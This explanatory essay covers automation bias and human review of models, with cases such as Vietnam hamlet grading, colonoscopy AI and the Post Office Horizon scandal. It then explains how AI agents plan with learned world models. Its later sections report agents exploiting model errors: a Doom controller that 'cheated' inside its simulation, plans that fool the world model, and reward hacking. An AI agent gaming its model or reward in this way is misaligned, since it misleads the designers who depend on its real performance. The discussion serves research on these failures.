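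Their figures support a weaker conclusion. More than four-fifths of the hamlets had a B or a C, so grades would often be close by luck. Advisers came within one letter of the residents' ratings in 69 per cent of hamlets, and chance alone would have produced 67 per cent. The correlation between the advisers' and residents' ratings was 0.07. Advisers were much better at judging security than schools, welfare and other development. Their correlation with the analysts was 0.53 for security and 0.14 for development. The interviewers also had to avoid the least secure hamlets, so nobody checked the grades there.

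Pool and colleagues found no evidence that advisers deliberately inflated their grades. Only one of 40 said that his superior's likely reaction affected his grades, and two said they had resisted pressure from Vietnamese district chiefs. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and the researchers accepted that some declines might have gone unreported. Body counts, the war's other well-known measure, were worse, and Mushen and Schroden write that some units inflated them to please headquarters.

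The advisers' circumstances seem to have shaped the grades more than any wish to please did.

| Adviser's situation | Districts | Grades more than one letter too high, by the analysts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Could use Vietnamese | 16 | 1 |
| Could not | 12 | 6 |
| Fewer than 40 hamlets to grade | 10 | 0 |
| 40 to 79 hamlets | 13 | 4 |
| 80 or more hamlets | 5 | 3 |

The groups are small, and the analysts could also be wrong, but the difference for language is hard to explain by chance. An adviser who cannot talk to villagers depends more on interpreters and officials, and one responsible for 80 hamlets cannot visit them all every month.

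In 1969 the United States replaced the advisers' overall judgement with a formula. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes how a computer combined the answers to 169 questions into scores between 1 and 5 and rounded them to whole numbers, so that a score of 4.4999 became a B and one of 4.5001 became an A. Planners used the security rating, among other factors, to allocate bombing missions. Hamlets just below a cut-off were therefore more likely to be bombed than nearly identical ones just above it.

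Dell and Querubin used this rounding to measure the effect of the bombing. Compared with no strikes, the average amount of bombing raised the probability that a village had a communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, where the average probability was 38 per cent. The worse security then showed up in the next quarter's score, which made further bombing more likely. The formula had removed some of the advisers' discretion, but planners still treated a rounded number as the actual condition of the hamlet.

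### Loss of skill

People who rely on a model to spot things may also become worse at spotting them themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Because a trial at the centres used the software only on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

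The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk speculated that overreliance on AI caused part of the fall, according to Fortune (2025).

The trial assigned which days used AI, but not which examinations came before or after its introduction, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with 31 per cent lower odds of finding an adenoma, but adjustment cannot account for unmeasured factors. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes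 Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against blaming AI alone. Workload is one alternative explanation, because tired doctors may miss more adenomas and the study counted 1,382 eligible examinations after the introduction, with and without AI, compared with 795 before.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years, so the doctors may just have searched less carefully, which would be easier to reverse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, however, describes evidence that doctors who use such software keep learning.

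If the fall is real, its importance depends on how often the AI is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors also lose 6 points whenever they work without it, a hospital gains overall only if it uses AI in more than 43 per cent of examinations (6/(8.1 + 6)). That threshold would rise to 74 per cent if the doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost 6 points through using AI on other days, because AI's gain over their original detection rate would then be only 2.1 points.

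### The Horizon case

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run many of these branches under contract. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with the amount its records implied. A gap could result from theft, a clerk's mistake or a software fault, and the count alone could not show which.

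When the Horizon software showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office usually treated it as money that the subpostmaster owed. Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of the faulty software, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

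The burden of proof moved to the subpostmasters in stages:

- **The software.** Subpostmasters had to accept Horizon's figure before they could start the next trading period. From 2005 they could no longer set a disputed sum aside within the system.
- **The contract.** It made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. The Post Office demanded payment without first showing that one of these had caused the shortfall.
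- **The law.** Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that computers worked unless there was evidence to the contrary.
- **The evidence.** Fujitsu and the Post Office held the detailed transaction logs and the records of known faults, which subpostmasters needed to rebut that presumption.

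Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 the judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He couldn't, and an order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted him.

The Court of Appeal described the same reversal in criminal cases when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021. It found that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by presenting Horizon as reliable and refusing to consider that it might not be.

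Even a rare fault would have mattered. Suppose 12,000 branches each submit 12 accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The Post Office could truthfully call the system 99.99 per cent accurate, yet it would produce about 14 false shortfalls a year, or about 230 in 16 years. Investigators see the accounts with shortfalls, where faults are far more common than in a random sample. Hundreds of separate complaints would have been good evidence of a fault, but many subpostmasters have said that the helpline told them nobody else was having problems.

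Misplaced trust is only part of the explanation. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that Williams was satisfied that senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office also had money and a reputation to protect, but the juries and judges had no such interest and believed the figures too. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, accepted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

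The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report deals with the human impact and compensation. The inquiry's list of issues, in its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), also includes the prosecutions and what executives knew and when. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest would appear in September at the earliest, and probably later. Police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

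### When people trust models too little

Despite these cases, statistical models have a long record of beating expert judgement. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing the two on tasks such as diagnosing illness and predicting success at college. The models were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clearly lost in 6 to 16 per cent. In most of the others the two did about equally well, and the model can still be the better choice in those cases because it usually costs less.

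People often reject a forecasting model once they have seen it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts of, for example, how well business students had done. They chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. In later experiments, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

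The American officers in Vietnam showed some of the same distrust. Pool and colleagues met staff at the higher headquarters who believed that they could not learn what they needed to know from machine records. Mushen and Schroden write that defence leaders dismissed the whole quantitative approach after the war, although the security grades had been fairly good.

Grove's review covers models working with the kind of data their designers expected, so it does not show that experts should defer to a model when its inputs are wrong or the system it represents has changed. In a famous example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, a formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it.

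### When a human check adds information

A reviewer helps when the errors they catch outnumber the good decisions they spoil. Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $d$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The check reduces errors only if

$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose two reviewers each override 2 per cent of the model's correct outputs. One can consult direct observation and corrects 70 per cent of the model's errors. The other sees only the model's display and corrects the 10 per cent of errors that look odd on it.

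| Model's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors after review with direct observation | Errors after review of the display alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 108 |
| 10 | 23 | 29 |

With the weaker model, the first reviewer halves the errors and the second adds a few. With the better model, both reviewers add errors, because there are so few to correct. The first reviewer would have to override fewer than 0.7 per cent of the better model's correct outputs to reduce the errors. A reviewer of a very good model should therefore override it only on strong evidence, such as a broken leg or an empty shelf.

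Experiments on people working with AI fit this pattern. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own, and to hurt when the AI was better.

A second reviewer looking at the same display adds little. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues repeated their flight task with two-person crews, the crews made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

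People need access to independent evidence, but access isn't enough. The students had accurate gauges and the radiologists had the images, and many of them still followed the machine. Making people commit to a judgement before they see the model's may help. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested measures of this kind, such as asking for a decision first or making people wait for the AI's suggestion. These reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but participants liked them less.

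There is also fairly good evidence that people check a system less well when they are short of time. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people spotted an automated system's failures well when monitoring was their only task, but badly when they had two other tasks. In Vietnam, the advisers with the most hamlets to grade gave the most favourable grades, though other differences between districts could explain that. Accounts of the warnings that commanders allegedly bypassed before the Minab strike also describe haste.

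Authority to stop a process has the least experimental support. In a further experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but accountability is not the same as the power to halt a process. The evidence for that power comes from cases. Castleton had time to ring 91 times and had counted his own cash, but nobody he rang was required to suspend the demand for payment while they looked for a fault.

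## How AI agents plan with learned world models and exploit their errors

An AI agent that plans inside its own world model usually acts without a person's approval, so the model's errors directly affect its behaviour. The agent may also compare thousands of plans, and a search that large tends to find ones the model overrates.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cube on a mark, and the agent that controls it sees only camera images. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, describe this kind of planning, which has seven steps:

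1. A neural network, the encoder, compresses the current image $o_t$ into a list of numbers, the latent state $z_t = E(o_t)$. This is the agent's state estimate.
2. The world model $h$ predicts the next latent state for a candidate action $a_t$, as $\hat{z}_{t+1} = h(z_t, a_t)$.
3. The model takes its own prediction as the new starting point and repeats the calculation for the next action in the plan. After $N$ actions this gives a rollout that ends in $\hat{z}_{t+N}$.
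4. A cost function $C(\hat{z}_{t+N}, z_g)$ compares the end of the rollout with $z_g$, the encoded image of the goal.
5. The planner changes the plan to lower the cost and returns to step 2, often many times.
6. The arm carries out the first action of the best plan, or the first few.
7. The agent takes a new image and plans again.

The cross-entropy method (CEM), which is widely used for step 5, improves a plan by repeated sampling. Suppose a cart has to stop 10 metres away, and the model predicts it rolls 2 metres for each unit of motor power. The planner tries powers of 1, 3, 6 and 8, for which the model predicts 2, 6, 12 and 16 metres. It keeps the two that end nearest the target, 3 and 6, and draws new candidates around their average of 4.5. If these are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6, the best two are 4.5 and 5.5. Their average is 5, for which the model predicts exactly 10 metres. In Sommer and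 Schilling's tests, CEM drew 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds and kept the best 30 each time, for a total of 9,000 rollouts per decision.

Gradients can reduce the computation needed for planning. Because the world model is a neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the plan's score. Starting from a power of 3, it would find that more power brings the cart closer and increase the power. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) improves five candidate plans with one gradient step each, looking three steps ahead. That takes 15 calls to the world model per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling method it replaced. Sommer and Schilling train a small network to improve a plan using the gradient and the score, and their method needs nine rollouts.

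Planning can fail at the scoring step even when the predictions are right. Many systems score a plan by the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's latent state. Sommer and Schilling prove that two world models that both predict perfectly can disagree about which of two goals is closer. They also tested a task called TwoRoom, in which the agent must go through a door to reach a point in another room, so a spot just across the wall looks close but takes a long walk to reach. With goals 100 steps away, CEM succeeded in 13.3 per cent of attempts when it used the distance, and in 73.0 per cent when it used a learned estimate of the remaining travel time with the same world model.

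### Training a policy inside the model

The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020, instead use a world model to train a policy. The agent gathers experience in the real environment and fits the model to it. It then rolls the model forward from recorded states, with its current policy choosing the actions, and adjusts the policy to raise the predicted rewards. The improved policy gathers more experience, and the cycle repeats. When the agent acts, the policy chooses an action directly from the current state, without simulating futures.

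This makes decisions fast, because the agent has done the heavy computation in advance. A planner is slower but can work out a plan for a situation that its training never covered. Spieler and Behnke combine the two by using a policy to propose plans and gradients to improve them. When they added this to Dreamer, the average score rose on all four tasks they tried, for example from 751 to 836 on a task that involves making a simulated cheetah run.

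Both approaches are vulnerable to errors in the model. A planner can encounter these errors at each decision, whereas a trained policy's behaviour has already been shaped by them. The trained policy also produces no rollout when it acts, so an engineer has none to inspect.

### How small errors add up

In a rollout, each prediction is the input to the next, so errors compound. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the real system's path at each step, the chance that it has left the path is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10 per cent, after ten steps and $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40 per cent, after 50.

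Lobel and Parr (2024) prove in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that this is the worst case for a 1 per cent error. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, for any state and action. After $t$ steps, the model's predictions and reality still overlap by at least $(1-\delta)^t$. They may overlap more because a rollout can return to the true path, as when a robot takes the wrong aisle in the simulation but still arrives at the right loading bay.

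The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, turns this into a limit on how far the model can misjudge a policy. If the model's one-step predictions are nearly right everywhere, its estimate of any policy's value is also nearly right, but the possible error grows roughly with the square of how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ as much as one now. Let $V^\pi$ be the total that policy $\pi$ really earns, $\hat{V}^\pi$ the model's estimate, and $r$ the model's largest error about the reward for a single step. Then

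$$\left|V^\pi - \hat{V}^\pi\right| \;\leq\; \frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The number $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100.

The original lemma is too pessimistic over long horizons, because it allows the model to misplace another 1 per cent of the whole probability at every step, even after the rollout has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr count only the probability that was still right, and get the smallest limit that holds in every case:

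$$\left|V^\pi - \hat{V}^\pi\right| \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-r}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

For a model that knows the rewards exactly and has a $\delta$ of 1 per cent, the limits are as follows.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Largest error, original lemma | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

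A simple case reaches the limit in the last row. A machine that never breaks down earns 1 at every step, for a total value of 100. A model that gives the machine a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure at each step estimates the value at only 50.3.

An agent that follows the policy its model ranks highest can do worse than the truly best policy by up to twice the limit on the model's error, since the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one. With a horizon of ten steps, this loss is at most 1.65 out of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, the maximum is 99.5 out of 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

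### Why search finds the errors

These guarantees depend on the model's largest error over all states and actions, but engineers usually measure its average error on recorded data. If a model predicts perfectly in 99 of 100 states and completely wrongly in the other, its average error is 1 per cent but its $\delta$ is 100 per cent. An agent that moved at random might seldom reach the bad state, but a planner will steer towards it if the model wrongly predicts a large reward there.

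This is model exploitation. It goes beyond the optimizer's curse, which would occur even if the model were equally accurate for every option, because the search leads to the regions where the model is least accurate. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that nothing keeps optimised action sequences close to the behaviour in the training data. They can therefore drive the model into latent states that were rare or absent in training, where its predictions may be badly wrong, and even small errors grow as the rollout continues.

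### An agent that cheated in its own simulation

In an early and well-known example, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses a version of the video game Doom where the player moves left and right to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

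In "World Models" (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded an agent moving at random in the video game Doom and trained a world model to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all. Sometimes it moved in a way that made a fireball disappear as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller was unusually well placed to find the model's weaknesses because it could read the model's internal state, like a player who can read the game's memory.

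Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's errors harder to exploit by adding randomness to the simulation. The model predicts several possible next frames with a probability for each, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
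|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulation was so predictable that the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller therefore scored well without cheating, but it could not learn to dodge.

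At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model because the simulation was now harder than reality. Its results still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps. Anyone who chose the temperature by the score in the model would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst real result of the five. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best setting only because they could also test in the real game.

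### When more planning makes a plan worse

The same problem affects recent planners. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran planners on three published world models and executed the plan in a simulator after every round of search. On a navigation task called Wall, where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, CEM's plans succeeded in 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds. They succeeded in 39 per cent after 30 rounds, its usual number, and in 28 per cent after 60. The model's predicted cost kept falling throughout.

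Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. The term comes from image recognition, where researchers can alter a picture until a classifier labels it a cat with high confidence, although no person would see one. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Among the problems solved in at least one round of planning, they measured the share that the final plan failed to solve. This share was between 14 and 68 per cent in seven combinations and 8 per cent or less in the other six.

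These rates overstate how much an agent could gain by stopping earlier. On Wall, CEM found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52 per cent). The best round differs between problems, and the agent can't tell which it is without trying the plan. Stopping every search at round 11 would have solved about 83 problems, compared with 58 after the full search. Wall is also unusual because some position labels in its training data disagreed with the images, and the failing plans exploited the mismatch. A model trained further on corrected labels solved 82 per cent of problems. Faulty labels therefore explain much of the damage on Wall, though Tian and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern on other tasks.

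The model's predictions give little warning that a plan will fail. Among the problems that CEM had solved at some round, the model's predicted cost was hardly any lower for plans that still worked than for plans that had stopped working. It distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where 0.5 is chance. Checking whether the predicted final state resembled the training data did no better. The model predicted that nearly all the failing plans would end in an ordinary state near the goal, because the planner had searched for plans with that predicted outcome.

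Limiting the plans to familiar actions cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent. On the cube task the share stayed at 16 per cent, because only 3 per cent of the planned actions had been outside the range of the training data. The failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

### Why exploitation is almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, asks whether a model can be wrong without being open to exploitation. It defines exploitation through rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in reality and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

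$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

A model is exploitable in this sense if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from their real performance. A model that underestimates every policy but ranks them all correctly is not exploitable.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains at least one policy and all its near neighbours, so that the probability of each action can rise or fall slightly. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches their ranking in the real environment or it gives them all the same value.

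A learned model can be right that increasing either of two policy settings helps, yet wrong about whether increasing one while decreasing the other helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse robot's policy sets how often it takes a shortcut and how often it drives at full speed. Near the current settings, each extra percentage point of shortcuts adds 3 to the policy's real value, and each extra point of full speed adds 1. The model's estimate is 2 for both, so it correctly predicts that both increases help. But if the robot takes the shortcut 2 points more often and drives at full speed 3 points less often, the real value rises by 6 − 3 = 3, while the model predicts a fall of 2 (4 − 6 = −2).

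Any mistake about how much one setting is worth relative to the other allows a trade of this kind. A model rules it out only if it gets these relative values right at every policy, and the paper proves that such a model also ranks all policies correctly. The argument also applies to reward hacking, in which an agent finds ways to score well on a reward that does not quite match what its designers want. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for rewards in 2022.

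The theorem still holds if the agent can choose only from policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, or only from policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

Still, the result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that a planner would find it or choose either policy. The reversal may also be tiny, and the researchers think small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's position and motor power vary continuously. A policy network with far fewer parameters than there are states can represent only a small part of all possible policies. That part may not contain any policy together with all its neighbours, so the theorem may not apply to it. The theorem also does not apply to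 a short list of fixed policies, such as five approved routes. The researchers leave open when an imperfect model is safe.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since small reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper goes on to limit their size. It calls a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if there are two policies that reality and the model rank in opposite orders, both by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Using Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, it proves that this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon is at most

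$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The formula assumes that the model knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 per step. It gives these horizons:

| Model's largest one-step error, $\delta$ | No reversal above 1 | No reversal above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 steps | 10 steps |
| 1% | 11 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.1% | 33 steps | 74 steps |

The horizon grows roughly with $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so a model ten times as accurate lets an agent look only about three times as far ahead.

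Within this horizon the agent can still lose more than $\varepsilon$. If the model prefers a policy by only 0.1 and that policy is really worse by 1.5, the model's margin is too small for this to count as a reversal above 1. Lobel and Parr's result limits the loss to $2\varepsilon$. With a $\delta$ of 1 per cent and a horizon of 11 steps, an agent that follows its model could lose up to 2 out of a possible 11.

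The limit holds for the worst possible model, and actual reversals can be much smaller. The paper compares two inaccurate models of a system with three states and a horizon of ten steps. The model with a one-step error $\delta$ of 81 per cent had a largest reversal of 0.66, against a limit of 8.8. The model with a $\delta$ of 64 per cent had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a limit of 8.5. The model with the larger error was less exploitable, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to the damage planning will do with a particular model. The formula is also hard to use directly because it needs the model's largest error, which tests on recorded data can miss.

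### Missed grasps that succeed in the model

Sommer and Schilling found a clear case of a planner exploiting a world model's physical errors. Their planner learns to improve plans by lowering the cost that a fixed world model predicts. They tested it with two world models, LeWM and PLDM, on a task in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and put it down at a goal. In some failures with LeWM, the arm missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm and travel to the goal.

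A planner can't fix this by searching more, because the model predicts that a missed grasp works as well as a successful one. The original training data came from expert demonstrations, which probably contain few misses, so the model had little chance to learn what happens after a missed grasp.

To correct the model, the researchers let the trained planner control the arm for 3,600 attempts, mixed the recordings equally with the expert data, and trained the world model further on the mixture. They then retrained the planner. This cycle is known as Dyna, after a method Richard Sutton proposed in 1991. The researchers ran it twice and reported whichever round did better on a separate set of problems.

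| World model | Success before | Success after | Share of possible improvement, before | Share of possible improvement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The last two columns, which Sommer and Schilling call the "hard" score, describe the same attempts as the other columns. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56 per cent of the problems, presumably because the cube often starts close enough to its goal. The hard score is the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner achieves. For PLDM before retraining, that is (85.3 − 56)/44, or 66.6 per cent.

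The evidence that retraining helps is stronger for PLDM than for LeWM. Each figure is the median of six planners, each tested on 150 problems. LeWM gained only three or four problems out of 150, which could be chance, while PLDM gained twelve. PLDM also seems to have needed both rounds, since it solved 83 per cent of the separate problems after the first and 90 per cent after the second.

The link between missed grasps and the improvement is less certain, because Sommer and Schilling describe this error only in LeWM, while the large gain came with PLDM, whose errors they don't describe. Retraining did make missed grasps much rarer in LeWM. They also say that retraining reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, and that nobody yet knows when exploitation will return.

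### A task with little sign of exploitation

Spieler and Behnke tested whether the version of their planner that uses Dreamer's world model exploits the model's errors. The task was Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright using only the joint in the middle. If the planner were exploiting the model, the predicted rewards would be much higher than the real ones. The differences were quite small across three separately trained agents with ten attempts each.

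The test covers a single task, on which this version of the planner averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points. The model evidently didn't predict large rewards that never came, but the test doesn't show how accurate it would be for an agent that often got the pendulum upright. Spieler and Behnke warn that models of other tasks may be less accurate. On some tasks, planning further ahead or optimising the plan for longer made their agent's results worse, as Tian and colleagues also found with longer searches.

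They suggest the gap was small because the agent planned only 15 steps ahead and replanned after every step. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction because each new observation corrects the state estimate. Sommer and Schilling's arm made 25 movements before it looked again, so it had time for only two plans in each attempt of this length, and at most one more chance after a missed grasp. Even frequent replanning would not have corrected the model, which could predict success for the same miss again.

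The pendulum planner also searched much less, calling its world model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for earlier planners on the same kind of task. It therefore had fewer chances to find an error it could exploit. Less search can't be the whole explanation, because Sommer and Schilling's planner used only nine rollouts per decision and still exploited errors. But that planner had practised against a fixed model, so it could learn the model's weaknesses during training.

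The training data differed too. The Dreamer-based agent kept updating its world model with data from its own attempts, which included the situations that the planner's choices led to. The models that Ha and Schmidhuber, Tian and colleagues, and Sommer and Schilling first tested had learned from data the agent hadn't collected, such as random movements or expert demonstrations. Sommer and Schilling later retrained their models on data from the planner's own attempts, which fits the improvement they saw. None of these experiments varied the data, the horizon, the amount of search and the frequency of replanning one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

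## How learned world models are tested and corrected

A planner can exploit a learned world model's errors, so accurate predictions on recorded data are weak evidence that an agent can rely on the model. Harder tests change the task, or let an agent act on the model's predictions and count how often the agent succeeds.

### Good directions without a good map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a program can nearly always make legal moves without keeping a record of the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

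Their main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to continue lists of directions such as "north, north-east, east". Each list began with the start and destination of the trip, and the models received no map. One model was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Both predicted a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97 per cent of new trips.

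The researchers then simulated detours like those a closed street might force on a driver. At each turn, there was a fixed probability that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows the share of trips for which the model still produced a valid route.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
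| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such trips would include at least one. Since 31 per cent of the trips failed, a single detour was probably enough to make most trips that included one fail.

Another test compared two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. Any continuation possible after one route must also be possible after the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions and found streets that crossed over others and ran in impossible directions. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

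In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they edited the activity to place the taxi next to its destination, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position. They could also work out where a legal turn would lead in 89 per cent of the cases they tested.

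Researchers traced a navigation model's failures to how it tracks its position. The model stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of the network. On long trips, while the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another can take over. The model then picks a turn that would be legal elsewhere. When the researchers intervened to strengthen the correct signal, the success rate on the hardest detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

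Much of the random-walk model's error, then, came from its state estimate and not from its map. For the shortest-route model, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 13 per cent of intersections, which agrees with the original verdict. Efficient routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, just as expert demonstrations rarely show a robot what happens after a missed grasp.

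### Orbits without a law of gravity

A second experiment tested whether a model that predicts well has also learned the rule behind its data. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from geometric patterns, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity also explained those paths and applied to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions, even in systems outside its training data.

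The researchers then trained the model further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance. This model's predictions were poor. The researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered the correct law when the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities.

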